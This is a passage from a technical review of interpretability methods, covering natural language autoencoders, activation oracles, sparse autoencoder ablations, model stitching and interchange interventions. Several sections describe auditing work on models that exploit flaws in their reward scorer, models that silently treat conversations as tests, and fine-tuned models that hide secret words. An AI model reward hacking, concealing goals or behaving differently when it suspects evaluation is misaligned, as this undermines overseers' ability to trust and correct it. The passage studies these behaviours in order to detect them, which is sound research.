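Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions became more informative during training. They used five tasks in which the context determines something that the activations should encode, and measured how often the descriptions revealed it. For three Claude models, the scores rose along with the variance explained. Some gains were small, such as from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification task for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tasks, so the tests are useful for comparing stages of training but aren't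 evidence that the descriptions add anything to the text.

### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

The small network shows how little the accuracy of a reconstruction can depend on whether the description is true. Its four activation vectors each have length 1, and their mean is (0, 0). Suppose a verbaliser describes the activations of network A in one of four ways, and the reconstructor learns the best response to each.

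| What the verbaliser writes | Best reconstruction | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| The lit pixel | The exact vector | 1 |
| The pixel opposite the lit one | The exact vector | 1 |
| "Right or top", or "left or bottom" | (0.5, 0.5) or (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 |
| "Horizontal" or "vertical" | (0, 0) | 0 |

A description that always names the opposite pixel gets a perfect score even though it is wrong, because the reconstructor learns that "left" stands for right. Correct descriptions that say only "horizontal" or "vertical" score zero, because the vectors for opposite directions cancel out. The warm start makes a complete reversal of meanings unlikely in practice, since both models begin with ordinary English, but minimizing the reconstruction error does not require them to keep the ordinary meanings of words.

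Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. There is some evidence of this in trained models. Chalnev independently developed a similar pair of models, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the pair's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than the model that wrote the descriptions.

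Training doesn't guarantee readable text either. In early experiments without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while the variance explained kept rising. To check the finished models for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The quality of the writing still declined steadily during training.

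*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim in a description separately, by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. This is a stricter test than one reconstruction score for the whole text, which can be high even if some of the claims are false.

### False details

Many descriptions contain false claims. Given activations from a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser for Opus 4.6 named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract the claims about the text from many descriptions and check them. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

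They found two signs that a claim is more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from the description usually increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to test single claims reliably. True claims were also more likely to appear in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. But neighbouring activations share much of their context, so a verbaliser could repeat the same mistake in their descriptions.

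Nobody can check claims about the model's internal state against the text in this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one such claim indirectly by measuring how often descriptions implied that Opus 4.6 was treating a conversation as a test. They took 50 tokens from each conversation and counted the conversation if the description of any of those tokens referred to testing. Only 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions counted, and both were about designing tests. In 10 of 16 real evaluations, more than 5 per cent of conversations counted, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned testing in its output. Rewriting the evaluations to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

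This is good evidence that the descriptions contain a signal, but the percentages depend on the arbitrary choice of 50 tokens. The descriptions also missed some clear cases. In one evaluation, they referred to being tested less often than the model's own writing did, and even the descriptions of tokens next to a statement about being tested did not mention testing.

Anthropic uses natural language autoencoders in audits before it releases a model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes cases from the training of Claude Opus 4.8 in which descriptions referred to a grader that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. Reconstruction scores don't measure how much the descriptions help, so the paper proposes tests modelled on auditing tasks.

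### Confidence and vague answers

Oracles also give false answers, usually without any sign of doubt. Torrielli and colleagues compared ways to measure an oracle's confidence on the secret-word task, with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. In the table, AUC measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance.

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
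|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer | 41% | 23% | 22% | 43% |
| Accuracy, choice among the 20 words | 65% | 53% | 59% | 55% |
| AUC, confidence the oracle writes as a number | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| AUC, agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| AUC, choice among the 20 words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The written number doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. On Gemma-2-9B it was almost always 100, and on Qwen3.6-27B it was higher on average for wrong answers. Sampling the answer 20 times and counting how often the most common one appears works much better.

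Restricting the oracle to the 20 words works best and shows why free answers fail. Almost every wrong free answer named none of the 20 words, and many were generic, such as "secret" or "password". In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle chose the right word when given the list, so its activations contained more information than its free answer did. But an auditor rarely has a list of possible answers, and using one gives up the oracle's main advantage over probing, which is that nobody has to choose the properties beforehand.

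According to Torrielli and colleagues, Jakkli and colleagues tested the Qwen3 oracles on safety tasks in 2026 and found about half of the free-form answers too generic to check. Such answers are hard to count as errors, so they can make an oracle look more reliable than it is. Scores can also depend on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings changed the scores by about 10 per cent in either direction.

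In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) trained oracles on text the target model had written, gave them activations from more layers and changed the formula for inserting those activations. They report that the oracles became much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. They also released a set of tests, AObench, because oracles may recover the input text, which makes them hard to evaluate.

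### Blind spots after fine-tuning

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle reads a model worse if it is trained on that model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", without writing it, and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations.

| Source of the oracle's training activations | Secret word named exactly |
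|---|---|
| The original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for copies trained only on the word game. The differences were smaller for copies also trained to refuse questions about the word, and all the oracles did worse on those copies.

The oracles with a blind spot still had information about the secret word. A linear probe on one of their own late layers could identify it far better than chance, and removing the weights that training had added to layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely to appear in the answer. One possible reason is that the word left a trace in all the training activations but was never the answer to a training question, so the oracles learned to ignore it.

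This happened in one model with a few artificial secrets, so it is unclear how common such blind spots are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had better results with an autoencoder made from the model under investigation, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The descriptions mentioned this hidden motive more often as training went on, and they helped automated auditors find it without access to the model's training data. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the same model, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge, and some of what it wrote may have come from them instead of the activation.

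### How far a describer carries over

Both methods can start from almost any transformer language model, but each trained describer is specific to the model it was built from. If we rotated a target model's residual stream, an oracle trained on the original would have the same problem as a probe moved from network A to B. Because the training procedure doesn't depend on the rotation, a new oracle built from the rotated copy should work as well as the old one did on the original.

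An autoencoder is also tied to one layer. For the version of Haiku 3.5 with the hidden motive, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network revealed the motive. One trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not, although its descriptions often mentioned particular flaws that the model exploited.

Describers transfer best to models closely related to their own. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles worked on fine-tuned versions without retraining, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between versions of Claude, though they did not study it carefully. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions that each had a secret word, then had the autoencoder describe the difference. This recovered the word for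 most versions, and training the autoencoder further on such differences improved the results for versions not used in that training.

Using one model to describe an unrelated one is harder. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tried this with earlier methods, which mostly failed or gave inconsistent results. Different describers also described the same activations differently, and it was unclear which descriptions, if any, were correct. Dictionary features that change with the random seed pose the same problem, but two texts are harder to compare than two directions.

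*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gets better results by training an adapter for each target model. The adapter is a small network that turns an activation from the target model into vectors that a shared describer can process as if they were tokens. The researchers first train the adapter to make the describer reproduce the input text, then train both to answer questions about that text. For a new target model, they can keep the describer fixed and train only a new adapter.

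A describer that had learned to answer questions from Llama's activations scored 0.347 on questions about Qwen3-4B's activations after receiving a new adapter. A describer trained entirely on Qwen3-4B scored 0.344, and an activation oracle scored 0.234. The score measures how close an answer is in meaning to the reference answer. The ability to answer questions therefore transferred between the models with no loss.

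The ability to read activations did not transfer, because each target model and each layer needs its own adapter. The paper's experiments indicate that the adapter supplies the facts from the activation, while training the describer mainly improves how it answers. The questions were about the input text, so the results show that an adapter can carry over information from that text, but not whether it can carry over hidden knowledge like that in the secret-word task.

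These describers all read the activations of language models. In *Neurons to Words*, Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger (2025) present a method for networks of any architecture, which writes the activations out as text. They applied it to the first layer of a small convolutional network that recognizes handwritten digits. The method replaces each of the layer's 1,568 activations per image with one of five letters, from z for zero to v for very high, using thresholds set separately for each of the layer's eight filters. They then fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, to turn the string of letters into a list of shapes, such as one corner, one vertical line and one checkerboard.

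The experiment covers only one layer of one network, though any network's activations can in principle be written as letters. The fine-tuned model learned only seven kinds of shape, from labels that describe the images rather than the activations. The method would also be hard to scale up. The 1,568 letters take up about 1,000 tokens, so a single residual-stream vector with 4,096 coordinates would need about 2,600 tokens, and Mistral 7B could process only three such vectors at a time. A new network would also require new thresholds and fine-tuning, because each position in the string corresponds to a particular unit.

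## Intervention experiments: does the network use what a description finds?

A layer can hold information that no later step uses, so an accurate description of its activations can still be wrong about how the network works. For example, unit 1 of network B separates right and bottom from top and left, but the output unit does not use its activation.

Showing that a network uses some information requires an intervention, which means changing activations during a run and observing the effect on the output. Probe accuracy, similarity scores and reconstruction errors can all be computed from recorded activations, without intervening.

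### Features of the activations and features of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, generalized this problem in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025). They argue that methods that decompose each layer's activations in isolation will probably find features of the activations, which explain the activations' statistics, and miss features of the model, which its later computations use. They mainly criticize sparse autoencoders, but their argument also applies to principal components and single units.

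A dictionary with four features, one per pixel, reconstructs Network A's activations perfectly with only one feature active at a time. But the output unit uses a single direction, along which both activations increase together, and this direction is at least 45 degrees away from every feature. It can be read directly from the output weights but not from the activations.

The Apollo researchers give several examples. In one, all the inputs lie on a complicated curve, but the network processes the two coordinates independently. The curve shows up in the activations, although it is a property of the data. In another, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder tends to learn one feature per combination, because then only one feature has to be active for each input instead of two.

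Sparsity determines whether an autoencoder learns separate features or combinations of them, regardless of which the network uses. If three features were active in each of two groups, separate features would require six to be active at once and combinations would require nine, so the autoencoder would learn separate features.

A third example is a layer of ten ReLU units that together approximate the square of a number. The next layer uses only one weighted sum of the ten, so nine of the ten dimensions are by-products. In the discussion of the essay, a reader pointed out that the gradient of the output with respect to the activations recovers the right direction. But the gradient depends on the next layer's weights, which supports the argument that activations alone are not enough. Inspecting the weights would be much harder in a layer whose 40,000 units compute 80,000 such functions in overlapping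 groups of ten.

The researchers argued that steering with a feature, or removing it, gives some evidence about whether the model uses it, but can't distinguish the model's own feature from a direction close to it. They were answering another reader, who thought such tests were enough. In Network A, for example, removing the feature for the right pixel changes the answer for that picture from 1 to 0, even though the network's own direction is 45 degrees away from that feature.

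A third objection was that knowing a model represents "red" and "square" is valuable even if the model divides them up differently. The researchers replied that the same defence would justify describing a network by its single units, which represent the activations without error. This reply seems to overlook that people can understand "red" far more easily than a list of unit activations. The argument is more convincing as a warning against treating features as the parts of a computation.

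The researchers acknowledge that they have no proof, which is why they used "may" in the title. They recommend using gradients, weights or several layers at once, but agree with a reader that ordinary crosscoders have some of the same problems. If a layer only rotates the curve in the first example, a crosscoder trained on both sides of that layer would still find the curve.

### Removing information

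In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which turns a probe into an intervention. They trained a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech, and removed the part of each activation vector that lay along the probe's direction w:

h − (h·w)w / ‖w‖².

Another probe might still find the property along a different direction, so they repeated the procedure until linear probes did no better than guessing. They then compared the language model's word predictions after this removal with its predictions after removing the same number of random directions. For BERT, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much removing the property affected the predictions. Likewise, in network B, a probe can read both units perfectly, but only removing unit 2 changes any answers.

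Removal can also have side effects. Suppose a layer stores two features along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads only the first feature must be orthogonal to the second, so it points along (0.8, −0.6). Removing that direction turns (1, 0) into (0.36, 0.48), which is 0.6 times the second feature's direction. The first feature is gone, but later layers receive a false signal that the second is present.

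Removing linear information may leave nonlinear information intact. No linear probe can distinguish horizontal from vertical pixels in network A, so amnesic probing for that property would stop without removing anything.

Researchers now often ablate, or remove, a single feature of a sparse autoencoder by subtracting the feature's direction, multiplied by its activation, from the activation vector. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested ablation on features that respond to one token, because the expected effect is clear. Ablating the feature for a word should lower that word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability.

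The control for each ablation was the ablation of another feature from the same dictionary with a similar level of activation. Ablating the tested features lowered the token's logit significantly more than the controls did in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary. The tested features have directions that resemble the token's own embedding, so subtracting them could lower the logit almost automatically. But the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests against features that resembled the embedding to a similar degree, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The effect was often small, though. Only 13 per cent of features for ordinary nouns changed the logit by more than 0.1, compared with 58 per cent for numbers.

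The result also depends on the dictionary. After an ablation, Cho and colleagues checked whether the token's rank in a readout from the same layer stayed within twice its earlier value. It did for 96 to 98 per cent of features in the LlamaScope dictionaries and 62 to 71 per cent in most of the others. They interpret this as a difference between families of autoencoders, but the models could also explain it, since the LlamaScope results come from Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, and the others from Gemma and GPT-2. The comparison within a single model, Gemma-3-1B, is more reliable, and there the figure was 91 per cent with one family of dictionaries and 68 per cent with another.

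A feature can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct name's logit was on average 3.73 higher than the other name's. Some autoencoder features responded strongly to one name, and ablating one of these features reduced the preference for that name by about 0.7. Yet the model was still correct on 98 per cent of prompts when 15 of them were ablated together. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56), so choosing features for their selectivity could mean choosing the less important ones.

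This was a small study with 16 names and simple sentence templates. The model may still have worked because other parts of the activations carried the same information. The 15 features accounted for only 31 per cent of the variance in the activations, so the other 69 per cent could have included copies of that information.

### Whether an ablation recurs

Comparing the directions of matched features from two seeds doesn't show whether the features have the same effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects directly in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Suppose ablating a feature changes the model's output by δ, and ablating its match from another seed changes it by δ′. The error is

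Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²,

where both sums run over a set of held-out images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. For example, a second effect in the same direction but half the size gives exactly 0.25.

| Model and layer | Features in the dictionary | Active per token | Matched pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% |
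| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second dictionary with one whose directions stayed random. The share of pairs that passed was lowest in the setting where the most features were active, as we might expect if sparsity determines the directions. But the three settings also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the table which difference is responsible.

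Most passes were predictable from the edited layer without running the rest of the model. If we compute the same error there, using the vectors that the two features add, it equals

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall sizes. The error is at least 1 − c²ρ² for any r. A pair with c = 0.7, the usual threshold in studies of stability, therefore has an error of at least 0.51 at this layer. Passing the test at this layer requires c to be about 0.87 or more, so counts of stable features that use the 0.7 threshold probably overstate how many have interchangeable effects.

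The prediction from the edited layer was wrong for 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting. It was wrong again for one of these pairs on new images, with an error of 0.178 at the edited layer and 0.451 at the output. Similar changes to a layer can therefore have different consequences, though this seems rare. The test measures agreement relative to the size of the first effect, so a pair could pass even if both ablations barely changed the output.

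### Steering with an edited description

A researcher can also replace information, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their natural language autoencoders. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, with "grab it" at the end of the line. The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

They edited the description so that it referred to a mouse, with cheese in place of carrots. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and took the difference Δ. Adding this difference to the original activation h gives

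h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength. With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself. At sufficient strength, the rabbit disappeared from the second line and most completions ended in "mouse" or "house". Overall the steering worked about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

This is evidence that the description identified something that affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the description, which included invented lines of verse. Those lines appeared in both versions, so their contributions should largely cancel in the difference. The edit contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely.

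In a second experiment, the model saw a formula that rewarded even numbers, followed by a request for a random odd number, and it almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering with a random vector did. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, which makes it more plausible that the vector changed how the model represented the reward. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

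A stricter test replaces the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited description. For the couplet, this had no effect on Opus 4.6. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the replacement consistently produced "mouse" when made at a layer where earlier work had found that the model plans the rhyme. The failure on Opus doesn't show that the description was false, because the reconstruction may have been too inaccurate, or the plan may have been spread over several tokens or layers.

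### Model stitching

Stitching joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a trained map. It is also an intervention, because it replaces all the activations of a layer. The weights of both networks stay fixed while the map is trained. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues showed that stitching could connect image classifiers trained with labels to networks trained without them, with little loss of accuracy.

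In language models, the linear maps that transferred probes between two Pythia models rely on the same idea, as do the adapters in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*.

The main objection to stitching is that the map may itself compute what the first network is supposed to provide. For example, if we stitch the raw four-pixel pictures directly to the output unit of A, a linear map from four numbers to two can learn the weights of A's first layer, and the combination answers every picture correctly. In 2025, Smith and colleagues reported that a stitching layer could even connect clusters of random noise to trained image classifiers. If each class has its own cluster, the map only has to send each cluster to a region that the later layers assign to the right class.

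Good performance after stitching shows that the first network separates the inputs in a way that a simple map can use. A useful control is to stitch an untrained network, or the raw inputs, to the second network with the same kind of map. Training the map to reproduce the second network's activations instead of the correct answers gives it less opportunity to learn the task.

### Any network, any algorithm

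The same problem affects attempts to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a map that turns the activations into new coordinates and assign some of these to each intermediate variable of the algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, replace one variable's coordinates in the first run with those from the second, convert everything back into activations, and run the rest of the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these tests in which the output matches what the algorithm would produce after the same replacement.

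*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map is unrestricted, any network that solves a task passes this test perfectly for any algorithm that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always have different activations, that every layer can produce every output, and that the network has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

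The small network shows why. One algorithm checks whether the lit pixel is on the horizontal axis and whether it is at the right or the bottom, and outputs 1 if the two answers match. This gives the correct output for all four pictures, although network A only adds two numbers. Suppose the map is a lookup table.

| Lit pixel | Activations in A | Horizontal? | Right or bottom? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
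| Right | (1, 0) | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Top | (0, 1) | No | No | 1 |
| Left | (−1, 0) | Yes | No | 0 |
| Bottom | (0, −1) | No | Yes | 0 |

If we copy "horizontal" from the left picture into the bottom one, the coordinates become "yes" and "yes". The table converts these into (1, 0), and the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also leads to one of the four rows, so the accuracy is 100 per cent.

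A rotation can't do this, because no direction in A separates horizontal from vertical. A linear map would therefore rule out this algorithm but accept a simpler one that computes "right or top" directly, because the sum of A's activations encodes that variable.

On the task of completing sentences with the right name, Sutter and colleagues reached perfect accuracy with nonlinear maps even on Pythia models with random weights. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task. They also trained maps of different complexity throughout Pythia-410M's training, in which the model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer nonlinear map was almost perfect from the start, while the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress much more closely.

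A lookup table should fail on inputs it has never encountered, and the maps did fail when the test sentences contained new names. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard, but an ordinary held-out test is not strict enough, because the maps still worked on new sentences with familiar names.

Interventions can still be useful despite this result, but they need an assumption about how the network encodes information. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, but with no restriction we can find almost any variable, including ones that the network never computes. Sutter and colleagues compare this to the earlier debate about how powerful a probe should be, and they have no general rule for choosing which maps to allow. Linear maps seem a reasonable default because their results tracked the model's learning, but even these sometimes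 scored higher than the model did on the task.

### What an effect depends on

Under such an assumption, interventions can show whether the network uses the information in a feature, which recorded activations alone cannot. If changing the feature alters the output in the predicted way, and comparable changes do not, then the network uses that information, at least for the output measured and the inputs tested.

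Suppose we ablate the feature for the left pixel in network A. The left picture's activations change from (−1, 0) to (0, 0), but the output remains 0, so the feature appears to be unused. However, the sum before the output unit replaces negatives with zero changes from −1 to 0. The ablation also changes the output from 0 to 1 for a picture with both the left and right pixels lit.

Trained networks show similar differences. In one set of dictionaries that Cho and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's logit about 30 times as much as those in the first quarter. But ablations in the first quarter disrupted readouts from later layers about 16 times as much as those in the last quarter, so measuring only the logit would make the early features seem unimportant.

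The choice of inputs can matter just as much. When Munigety reworded the prompts or used new names, the features mostly responded as before, but their effects on the answer became much weaker. A label based on when a feature is active could therefore remain correct on new data even though a claim about what the feature does no longer holds.
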